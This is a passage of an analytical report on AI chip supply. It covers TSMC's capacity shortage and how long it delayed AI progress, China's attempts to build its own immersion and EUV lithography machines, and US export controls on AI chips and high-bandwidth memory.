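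Progress might still have been faster with more chips. Estimating how much faster would require knowing how many chips developers would have had if TSMC had invested more, which nobody knows. Unfilled orders are a poor guide, because customers may order more than they need when supplies are short. Even if TSMC had filled every order, some chips might have sat unused for lack of memory, power or finished data centres. Scarcity may also have pushed developers to find more efficient methods.

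A rough calculation shows what different answers would imply. If developers would have had k times as much compute without the shortage, and their compute grows by a factor of s each year, the shortage has set their compute back by

ln k / ln s years

An analyst on TSMC's July call assumed that demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below was 30 to 50 per cent above supply. Wei said only that the gap was "very big". The table applies the analyst's range, and a more extreme case, to compute that grows 2.5-fold a year. The last column also accounts for better algorithms, assuming they triple efficiency each year with or without the extra chips.

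| Compute without the shortage | Delay in compute | Delay in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times actual | 3.4 months | 1.6 months |
| 1.5 times actual | 5.3 months | 2.4 months |
| 2 times actual | 9.1 months | 4.1 months |

If the analyst's range is about right, the shortage delayed AI by a few months at most. The delay was probably shorter for frontier developers, since they got more than their share of the scarce chips. The delay could have been longer if having fewer chips for experiments also slowed algorithmic progress.

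### How customers responded

Many customers responded by committing earlier. Cloud companies now ask TSMC directly for capacity, even when they buy their chips from a designer such as Nvidia. This helps them compete with each other for supply, but total supply will not grow until TSMC builds new fabs. Early commitments make building those fabs less risky for TSMC, particularly if customers cannot cancel.

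Others looked for a second foundry. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that Tesla uses both TSMC and Samsung for its next AI chips. It also reports more interest in Samsung's fabs and rumours of major customers for Intel's coming 14A process. Patel says Apple, which TSMC's AI customers have partly displaced, is also talking to other manufacturers.

Switching foundries takes years because engineers design a chip for one foundry's process. Wei says they need two to three years to learn to use a new process fully, and one to two more to reach high production. Thompson says no customer wants to switch first, since a failed chip could cost it far more than switching would save. Intel and Samsung therefore struggle to win the orders that would help them improve.

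Packaging is easier to move to another supplier. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging lines were so full that they limited its customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's rival process, EMIB-T. A customer can have TSMC make the chip and Intel package it, which weakens TSMC's control over packaging but brings more business to its fabs.

The most ambitious attempt to reduce reliance on TSMC is Terafab, a plan by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX to make chips in Texas for cars, robots and AI data centres in space. Intel joined in April 2026. Musk intends to start with standard equipment, modify it to work faster, and build his own machines for any steps that hold up production. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects the project to take five to ten years.

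Terafab may even add to TSMC's capacity. Wei confirmed in October that the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use the site (박, 2026, *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*). He was flexible about who would own it but insisted that TSMC run any fab. Musk had said a week earlier that his own companies would build and operate Terafab, though TSMC could sublet part of it. Chipmakers reportedly worry that a customer so closely involved in manufacturing would learn enough to become a competitor.

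### TSMC's position in late 2026

TSMC has not yet lost much business because of this. Its revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 41 per cent more than a year earlier in dollars, and it kept 66 per cent of that after production costs. It expects revenue for the whole year to grow by about 44 per cent. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply-chain sources who say the company is using its bargaining power more openly. According to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

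TSMC is now building more. In July it raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and promised another $100 billion for Arizona, with no fixed schedule. It is also adding 3-nanometre fabs, although it does not normally expand a process that has reached its planned capacity. 张 reports in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* that TSMC is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, up from its usual four or five.

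Competition may be part of the reason TSMC raised its budget, as Thompson predicted. Wei said in October that TSMC did not want to leave business to others, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. But in July he had attributed the bigger budget to rising demand and more expensive machines. A supplier that held back chips to slow AI would not build more in response to competition or demand, so a deliberate shortage could last longer than this one. It would also give customers a stronger reason to pay for Samsung, Intel or Terafab to catch up.

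TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so to meet its budget it needs to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter, more than in any earlier quarter of the year. Analysts' forecasts of its 2027 spending average $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. Most of the chips from that investment would arrive in 2029 or later, by which time Patel expects the supply of EUV machines to be the tighter limit.

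## China's attempt to build its own lithography machines

An unplanned shortage led TSMC's customers to start looking for other suppliers. Chinese chipmakers have a stronger reason to look, because they have had no legal way to buy EUV machines since 2019 and the MATCH Act would cut off the immersion machines they can still get. Their case is a good test of the objection that controlling a chokepoint encourages others to build a replacement.

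Chinese companies have bought permitted machines while they could, used multipatterning to print finer features with them, and started to build their own. Only domestic machines would end their dependence on ASML, but stockpiling and multipatterning give them time to develop those machines.

### Buying machines early

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) gives a total of 343 immersion machines, including 270 from ASML that can make 7-nanometre chips. The two counts cover different years and models. "Stockpiled" is a loose term, since most of the machines are already in use in fabs.

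*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone, for $5–7 billion. It attributes these purchases to the two-year gap between the American controls of October 2022 and the Dutch controls of September 2024. Chinese companies may again be buying ahead of tighter controls. *Les ventes d’ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* (Rochefort, 2026) reports that ASML's sales in China more than doubled in one quarter this year while Congress was considering tighter rules. Some of that increase was probably a recovery from a weak second quarter, and ASML says Chinese companies are also building many new fabs.

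The 90 machines from 2024 could make a lot of chips. Most of them can process at least 275 wafers an hour, which is a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million passes a year for each machine. Together they could make

90 × 2.4 million ≈ 216 million passes

A 7-nanometre chip made this way needs roughly 100 passes, so the machines could process about 2 million wafers a year if they never stopped. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies. These are the pieces of silicon that it packages into AI processors, and each of its newer processors contains two. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size that a lithography machine can print. Even if only a fifth of them worked, Huawei would need about 130,000 wafers to meet its target.

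A shortage of lithography machines therefore cannot be the main reason China makes so few AI chips. Many of the machines make other products, and a 7-nanometre production line also needs etching, deposition and inspection machines that export controls restrict. A ban on further sales of immersion machines would do little to reduce Huawei's output for some years, unless the existing machines broke down.

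### Multipatterning at SMIC

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, although it had no EUV machines. It made them with immersion machines and multipatterning. The simplest kind of multipatterning prints every second line of a pattern, etches those lines into the wafer, and then prints the missing lines in the gaps. If the second pass is slightly out of place, the lines are unevenly spaced and the chip may fail.

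A more advanced kind, self-aligned quadruple patterning, gets four lines from each one that the machine prints. With printed lines 80 nanometres apart, for example, it works like this:

1. The machine prints the lines in a temporary material.
2. The fab covers them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line.
3. It removes the original lines. Two thin walls remain where each line stood, so the walls are 40 nanometres apart.
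4. It coats and etches again, using the walls as the new lines, and ends up with lines 20 nanometres apart.
5. The lithography machine prints further patterns that mark where to cut the lines, and the fab etches the finished pattern into the chip.

The film settles evenly on both sides of each line, so the fab does not have to align the new lines with a second pass. It still has to align the cuts, and every round of coating and etching can introduce errors. TrendForce (2025) reports that SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, patented a version of this method in late 2023 for chips comparable to the 5-nanometre node.

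The American Enterprise Institute estimates that a Chinese fab needs 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV. It counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7-nanometre chip. About a dozen of the layers are so fine that an immersion machine must expose them two to four times.

The extra passes also reduce yield, the proportion of chips that work. If each extra pass spoils a fraction e of the chips, the proportion that survives n extra passes is

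(1 − e)ⁿ

Exposing 12 layers four times each, instead of once, adds 36 passes. If each extra pass spoils 1 per cent of the chips, 70 per cent survive, but at 3 per cent only a third do. Small improvements in accuracy therefore greatly increase the number of working chips.

SMIC's 5-nanometre process appears to be expensive and low-yielding, though the estimates are rough and second-hand. TrendForce cites a cost per wafer up to 50 per cent above TSMC's and a yield as low as 33 per cent. The American Enterprise Institute gives an added cost of 40 to 50 per cent and a yield as low as 20 per cent. If SMIC's wafers cost 50 per cent more and TSMC's yield were 80 per cent, each working SMIC chip would cost 3.6 times as much as TSMC's at a 33 per cent yield, and six times as much at 20 per cent.

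SMIC may improve its yields. Liang Mong Song, who came to SMIC from TSMC and Samsung, raised the yield of its 14-nanometre process from 3 to 95 per cent in less than a year. But each further node needs more lithography passes, and *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites experts who doubt that going much further would make economic sense. A government that wants AI chips badly enough can pay for low yields, but it cannot as easily make up for the machine time that the extra passes take. The American Enterprise Institute puts China's capacity at only 1 to 2 per cent of that of the United States and its partners.

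### Domestic immersion machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, is China's oldest lithography company. It has mostly sold machines for packaging and other undemanding work. In the early 2010s it earned about $50 million from a basic DUV machine, then discontinued it because too few customers wanted it. In 2023 a shareholder posted that SMEE had built a machine for 28-nanometre chips, but soon deleted the post.

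Yuliangsheng, a newer company that belongs to SiCarrier, has moved faster. It was founded in 2022, and by September 2025 SMIC was testing its immersion machine. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE now work for Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company that has begun producing immersion machines and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

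Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* compares this with the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML delivers in a typical year. The Chinese machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre features in one pass and could reach 7 nanometres by multipatterning. Its closest ASML equivalent came out in 2008. Nobody has published its speed or how accurately it aligns layers, figures that would show whether it can do multipatterning at a tolerable yield. JP Morgan's analysts similarly warned that building a handful of machines is different from building machines fit for mass production.

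The first machines will go to SMIC and two other chipmakers for testing. Many important parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries of those parts have held output to five machines this year. Japan could therefore slow the project with its own export controls. Replacing the 343 immersion machines China already has would take about 17 years at 20 machines a year, or about three and a half years at 100 a year, which Patel called "a shot in the dark" for 2030.

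### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML engineers working under false names finished it in early 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters published the story in December.

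Huawei coordinates the government project, which involves thousands of engineers. Some parts come from old ASML machines and others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand dealers and intermediary companies. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus for each success. The weakest part is the optics, because the researchers have struggled to obtain anything like Zeiss's mirrors. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

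Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. Less light means a longer exposure for each wafer, so a machine with a sixth of the power would work at very roughly a sixth of the speed. Tom's Hardware also reports that another group, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converts 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 per cent.

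### The suspected ASML machine

In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders of a concern that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one, according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri, in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. That would not rule out a sale by a previous owner. But Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, note that a month later nobody had made public any evidence that a machine had reached China.

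Even if the suspicion is correct, one machine could not make many chips. By Patel's figures, it could supply about 0.3 gigawatts of AI chips a year, compared with more than 70 gigawatts from the machines installed outside China. The Chinese owner would also have to run it without ASML's engineers and spare parts.

The greater danger is that Chinese engineers would copy an ASML machine. Gilli and colleagues think the engineers could learn a good deal about individual components and some of the design choices. They would not learn how ASML makes thousands of delicate processes work together, since much of that knowledge comes from years of trial and error and isn't visible in the finished machine. For example, measuring a mirror would not show an engineer how to polish another like it, or why ASML rejected earlier versions.

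Even if China copied a lithography machine, it would still need suppliers who could consistently make each part to the required standard, and fabs that could use the machine to make working chips. China also lacks some of the materials. Chinese companies have less than 1 per cent of the market for the light-sensitive coatings used in DUV lithography, and have barely started work on coatings for EUV.

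### When China could replace ASML

In a June 2026 forecast for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Low, Turner and Dean estimate when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use, at 7 nanometres for immersion and 5 nanometres for EUV. A machine that has only produced light or a few test chips does not count.

They measure how long ASML and its customers took to get from one stage to another, then add that time to the year when China reached the earlier stage. They do this in two ways, first by starting from when each industry began the work, and second by matching China's best machine in 2025 to an old ASML machine.

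| Machine | Where China started | Comparable period for ASML and the industry | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | SMEE founded, 2002 | First DUV research machine to 7 nm chips, 1988–2018 | 30 | 2032 |
| Immersion | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | ASML's first DUV machine to 7 nm chips, 1991–2018 | 27 | 2038 |
| Immersion | 28 nm prototype, 2025 | Similar machine to one capable of 7 nm, 2007–2015 | 8 | 2033 |
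| Immersion | 28 nm prototype, 2025 | Similar machine to 7 nm chips, 2007–2018 | 11 | 2036 |
| EUV | National plan naming EUV as a goal, 2015 | Research consortium to 5 nm chips, 1997–2020 | 23 | 2038 |
| EUV | Huawei's push, 2021 | Research consortium to 5 nm chips, 1997–2020 | 23 | 2044 |
| EUV | Prototype, 2025 | Later demonstration machine to 5 nm chips, 2008–2020 | 12 | 2037 |
| EUV | Prototype, 2025 | Early demonstration machine to 5 nm chips, 2006–2020 | 14 | 2039 |

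Low and colleagues conclude that a forecast should start from the mid 2030s for immersion machines and the late 2030s for EUV, and then move earlier or later if there are good reasons. They give many reasons for moving it in each direction.

China might be faster than ASML was because ASML has already found out what works. For example, ASML tried xenon in its light source before it settled on tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. They can also hire ASML's former staff, steal its secrets, buy foreign parts and take apart the DUV machines they own. Lithography is among the targets of a $48 billion state fund, so suppliers need not wait for proof that EUV will be profitable. AI systems could help write the machines' software and simulate experiments, and Low and colleagues treat this as one of the largest uncertainties. A different light source, such as the particle accelerator being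 developed by researchers at Tsinghua University, could also save time, but it is a long way off.

China could take longer than ASML did because its suppliers and chipmakers have less experience. ASML bought optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, companies that led the world before EUV existed, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university laboratories. ASML also developed its machines alongside TSMC, Samsung and Intel, whose engineers could tell whether a defect came from the lithography machine or from another step. SMIC's engineers have less experience at this. Controls on other equipment also make it harder for Chinese fabs to run the advanced processes on which they would test a new machine.

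The estimate for EUV seems stronger than the one for immersion. One reason ASML's customers did not make 7-nanometre chips in 2007 was that the whole industry was still several nodes away. SMIC already makes them on ASML's machines, so a Chinese toolmaker does not have to wait for chipmakers to invent a process. That could take years off the immersion forecast. China has no such process for EUV, and its EUV prototype depends on foreign parts.

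Other predictions look further apart than they are, because they concern different stages.

| Who made the prediction | Immersion machines | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| Khan, 2019 | Competitive lithography industry very unlikely within a decade | Same |
| People close to the project, in Reuters, December 2025 | – | First working chips from the prototype around 2030 |
| Patel, March 2026 | Fully domestic by 2030 | Working by 2030, but few made |
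| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale 7 nm use in the mid 2030s | Large-scale 5 nm use in the late 2030s |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within a decade |

The UBS estimate comes from TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, which is a measure of the gap rather than a forecast of when China will close it.

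These forecasts largely agree on EUV. If China has a working machine in 2030 and then needs the five to seven years that ASML took, it will reach mass production between 2035 and 2037, close to the date Low and colleagues give. The forecasts for immersion differ by perhaps five years. Aishengna's start of production in July does not show which is right, because five machines for testing are consistent with either. SMIC using the machines to make chips for sale would be better evidence.

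### Whether the controls sped China up

ASML's executives say that refusing to sell to China makes it develop its own technology faster. According to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Fouquet in May 2026 compared China to a person stranded in a desert without food, who would soon start a garden. At an event in November, he argued for a balance in which ASML sells China some technology, but not too soon, the Chinese news site Guancha reported.

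The dates partly support this view. China began aggressively recruiting chip experts from abroad in 2019, the year the Dutch blocked the first EUV sale. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 and turned to backing Chinese toolmakers. SiCarrier followed in 2021, Yuliangsheng in 2022 and Aishengna in August 2023, two months after the Dutch announced their first controls on immersion machines. Chinese toolmakers' share of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases rose from about 10 per cent to 35 per cent in the three years to 2025.

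Export controls also gave Chinese toolmakers customers, which money had not bought them. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous author who claims 30 years in the industry, thinks that continued sales of some immersion machines would keep Chinese rivals out of the market for good. Nikon's experience suggests that the market is hard to break into. The author rates Nikon's immersion machines as highly as ASML's, but Nikon has only about 1 per cent of the market.

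China was trying to replace foreign lithography long before anyone restricted immersion machines. The government backed SMEE from 2002, tried again in 2008 and made EUV a national goal in 2015. Since the end of 2025 it has also required new fab capacity to use at least half domestic equipment, even where foreign machines are still legal to buy. The controls may have encouraged that rule, but the government would probably keep favouring domestic machines if the controls ended. The people who told Reuters about the EUV project said that export restrictions had slowed China for years. They know the project first-hand, so their account is better evidence than predictions by a company that wants to keep selling.

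By 2025 Chinese companies supplied more than 40 per cent of the country's etching and deposition equipment, but only 18 per cent of its lithography equipment, most of that for older chips and packaging. Chinese toolmakers may have advanced less in lithography because fabs could still buy from ASML, or because lithography is harder. Both explanations are probably true, but these figures are not enough to separate their effects.

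The controls most likely made China try harder while depriving it of machines, parts and expertise. For a government that wants to slow China, the important figure is how long China goes without EUV machines. Chinese fabs could have had them from about 2020 without the ban. If China has its own in large-scale use by 2037, the ban will have kept its fabs without EUV for 17 years. That would be true even if the ban led China to develop its machines ten years sooner than it would have done had it been able to buy from ASML. The harm to the West comes later, when ASML has a competitor and the ban no longer works.

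The benefit of a ban is smaller for immersion machines. China already has hundreds of them and may produce its own in volume within two to ten years. A ban starting now would deny China only additional machines during that time, and it would give Aishengna customers.

A worldwide halt to EUV machine sales, meant to slow all AI development, could lead to a replacement for ASML's machines sooner than a ban on sales to China alone. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would need another source of EUV machines as much as SMIC does. Their engineers, who helped ASML make EUV work, could help Nikon, Canon or a new company do the same. Their governments might pay for this work and allow the sale of parts that they now keep from China.

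### Servicing and copying

Stopping service on ASML's machines in China may help China more than stopping sales would. @lithos_graphein argues that if ASML had to abandon its roughly 350 immersion machines there, worth more than $25 billion, Chinese engineers would be free to take them apart and collect data that even the fabs cannot now see. ASML uses that data to improve its designs. Fouquet says someone else would immediately service the machines under another brand. He says this has already happened with other companies' equipment, and the fabs using it kept running.

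The American Enterprise Institute draws the opposite conclusion. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. With continued service, the machines could run indefinitely. Chinese fabs are already preparing to do without ASML's service. Tom's Hardware reports that they have used independent engineers and unofficial parts to keep older ASML machines running.

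Neither Fouquet's example nor those repairs show that a fab could keep an immersion machine accurate enough for multipatterning, which needs much finer alignment than printing a layer in one pass. Without ASML's help, a machine might keep making ordinary chips for years while the yield of AI chips fell.

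## Limits on AI chips and memory sold to China

A Chinese fab can use an ASML machine for years after the last delivery, but a chip designer uses up memory with every AI chip it ships. A ban on memory, or on finished AI chips, should therefore have an effect much sooner than a ban on machines. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022 and sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since the end of 2024. Huawei had enough warning of the memory ban to build a stockpile, which it was still using in 2026.

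### The rules since 2022

The first rule covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its two best chips and sold the new versions to China. A year later the United States based the rule mainly on computing performance instead, according to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from ICLE, an American law and economics institute. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less computing power but plenty of memory.

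| Date | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Barred Nvidia's A100 and H100; Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China |
| October 2023 | United States | Barred the A800 and H800; Nvidia made the H20 |
| December 2024 | United States | Barred advanced HBM |
| April 2025 | United States | Stopped sales of the H20 |
| July 2025 | United States | Promised licences for the H20 |
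| January 2026 | United States | Began considering licences for the H200 case by case |
| August 2026 | China | Let in the first H200s |
| November 2026 | Nvidia | Said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China |
| November 2026 | United States | Extended its controls to data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies |

The United States has also used chips to win concessions. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the return of Nvidia's sales in China to the resumption of Chinese mineral exports.

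The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so allowing its sale to China was a large relaxation on paper. But *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. The Chinese government also requires import licences, and in August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the two companies had to keep most of their American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

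Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. It then stopped selling them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. China could have had more chips if its own government had wanted them, so American rules do not fully explain its shortage.

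The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold is

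12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 H100s

Frontier developers use tens of thousands of chips at once, so the threshold leaves Chinese companies very little computing power. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The United States suspects that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand pass chips on to China, so the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to those countries, except for most purchases by American companies.

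### Stockpiling before the rules

A company can keep using chips it bought before an export rule banned their sale. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, on H800s, which the United States had barred from sale to China more than a year earlier.

Huawei stockpiled parts for its Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC made for Huawei in violation of American controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (TrendForce, 2025) cites a lower estimate of just over 2 million dies from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Huawei used shell companies to get the dies.

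China could get high-bandwidth memory legally because the United States gave so much notice of its ban. Bloomberg learned of the plan in August 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The government announced the ban on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in those four weeks, by Patel and colleagues' count, and China's total stock came to 13 million.

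Dividing 13 million stacks by eight gives enough memory for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI is more cautious. It assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stacks and that 80 per cent of its chips survived packaging, which leaves

13 million × 0.8 × 0.8 / 8 ≈ 1.04 million chips

The table shows how many months of Huawei's output each estimate would support, if every chip were a 910C.

| Huawei's yearly output | 1.04 million chips' worth (Epoch AI) | 1.6 million chips' worth (Patel and colleagues) |
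|---|---|---|
| 507,000 (2024) | 25 months | 38 months |
| 805,000 (2025) | 16 months | 24 months |
| 1.5 million (2026) | 8 months | 13 months |

The 2025 row is the best guide, since Huawei used most of the memory that year. Huawei also made some older 910Bs, which need half as much memory, so the stock would have lasted slightly longer than shown in the table. At the 2025 rate, the 7 million stacks that arrived between the announcement and the deadline were enough for 8 to 13 months of output. If the rule had taken effect the day it was announced, Huawei might have run short about a year sooner.

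CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, stockpiled chipmaking tools ahead of a US restriction that never came. It expected the United States to put it on the list of restricted companies in 2024, and Patel and colleagues say it bought years' worth of tools in preparation.

### High-bandwidth memory as a chokepoint

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's chip output to collapse in 2026 because they thought its foreign memory would be nearly gone and CXMT could make enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025.

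| Source of memory | Ascend model | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

On these figures, the forecast for Chinese HBM was about right, but Patel and colleagues had underestimated how many chips Huawei could make without HBM. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the kind of memory found in phones, which CXMT already made in large amounts. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, against 4 terabytes for the 950DT, so Huawei sells the 950PR for reading users' prompts rather than for writing the answers, which needs faster memory. Half of Huawei's output in 2026 is this more specialised chip, which it designed to work around the HBM shortage.

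The evidence that Chinese companies are making HBM is mixed. In late October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type, within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like the previous generation. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a source it would not name. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may therefore be too high, or some of that memory may be foreign.

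Rising prices confirm the shortage. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT would offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which costs about $40,000 and has twice the memory speed. At the 950DT's new price, the B300 offers almost twice as much per dollar. Chinese companies also buy memory through unofficial channels, where Popa says it can cost several times the normal price.

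China's own requests support this. In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM. Patel and colleagues note that the officials did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

The memory ban may have prevented most of Huawei's potential output. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, because SMIC could supply the logic dies. Epoch AI's totals imply that each 910C has about 0.8 times the compute of an H100, so those chips would have equalled at least 4 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei's actual output to equal 880,000 H100s. The comparison depends on how many good dies SMIC could have made, and Patel and colleagues had already misjudged Huawei's 2026 output once. But even if SMIC could have supplied only half the dies they estimated, Huawei would still produce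 less than half the compute it could have produced without the ban.

CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis, Patel's research company, expects the wafers it starts for HBM to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI used these figures to work out how Nvidia's lead over Huawei would change if Huawei had only Chinese HBM. It multiplied Nvidia's advantage in usable memory by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte:

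2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Memory accounts for most of the gap in 2026, but by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips matters nearly as much. Those chips are weak largely because the older ban on EUV machines keeps SMIC at about half of TSMC's transistor density. The memory ban thus worked within one to two years but may become much less effective within four. The EUV ban took longer to matter, and its effect is likely to last longer.

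Even a fast expansion of Chinese memory production would leave Huawei well behind Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make chips equal to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030 if China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. It expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s in 2028.

### Smuggling, renting and copying

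Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all its AI compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, which supports the lower end of that range. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Trade statistics also fit smuggling on this scale. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

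Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese developers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published in May 2026, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most that could be available to them, not an estimate of what they use. Rented chips are easy to get and work as well as any others. ByteDance trained its Seed models on an American cloud and has rented Nvidia's Blackwell chips from Oracle and Google. But the owner can cut off a customer at once, and the November rule may cut off many of them, though it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

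Chinese developers have also needed less compute than expected. DeepSeek reported spending $5–6 million on the training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, a competitor to OpenAI's o1. Critics replied that this figure left out research, staff and anything DeepSeek had learned from other companies' models. Part of the saving came from programming around the H800's slow links, which would have left its processors waiting for data. DeepSeek assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication. American developers can use similar methods on more chips, so better methods let China do more without necessarily closing the gap.

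Distillation, or training a model on a better one's outputs, does help developers who are behind. DistilBERT needed only 3 per cent of the training compute of the model it was distilled from, but DistilBERT is old and very small. There seems to be no comparable figure for how much compute Chinese developers save by distilling American models. Any saving applies only to training, and a company that has copied a model still needs chips to run it for customers.

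### China's share of AI compute

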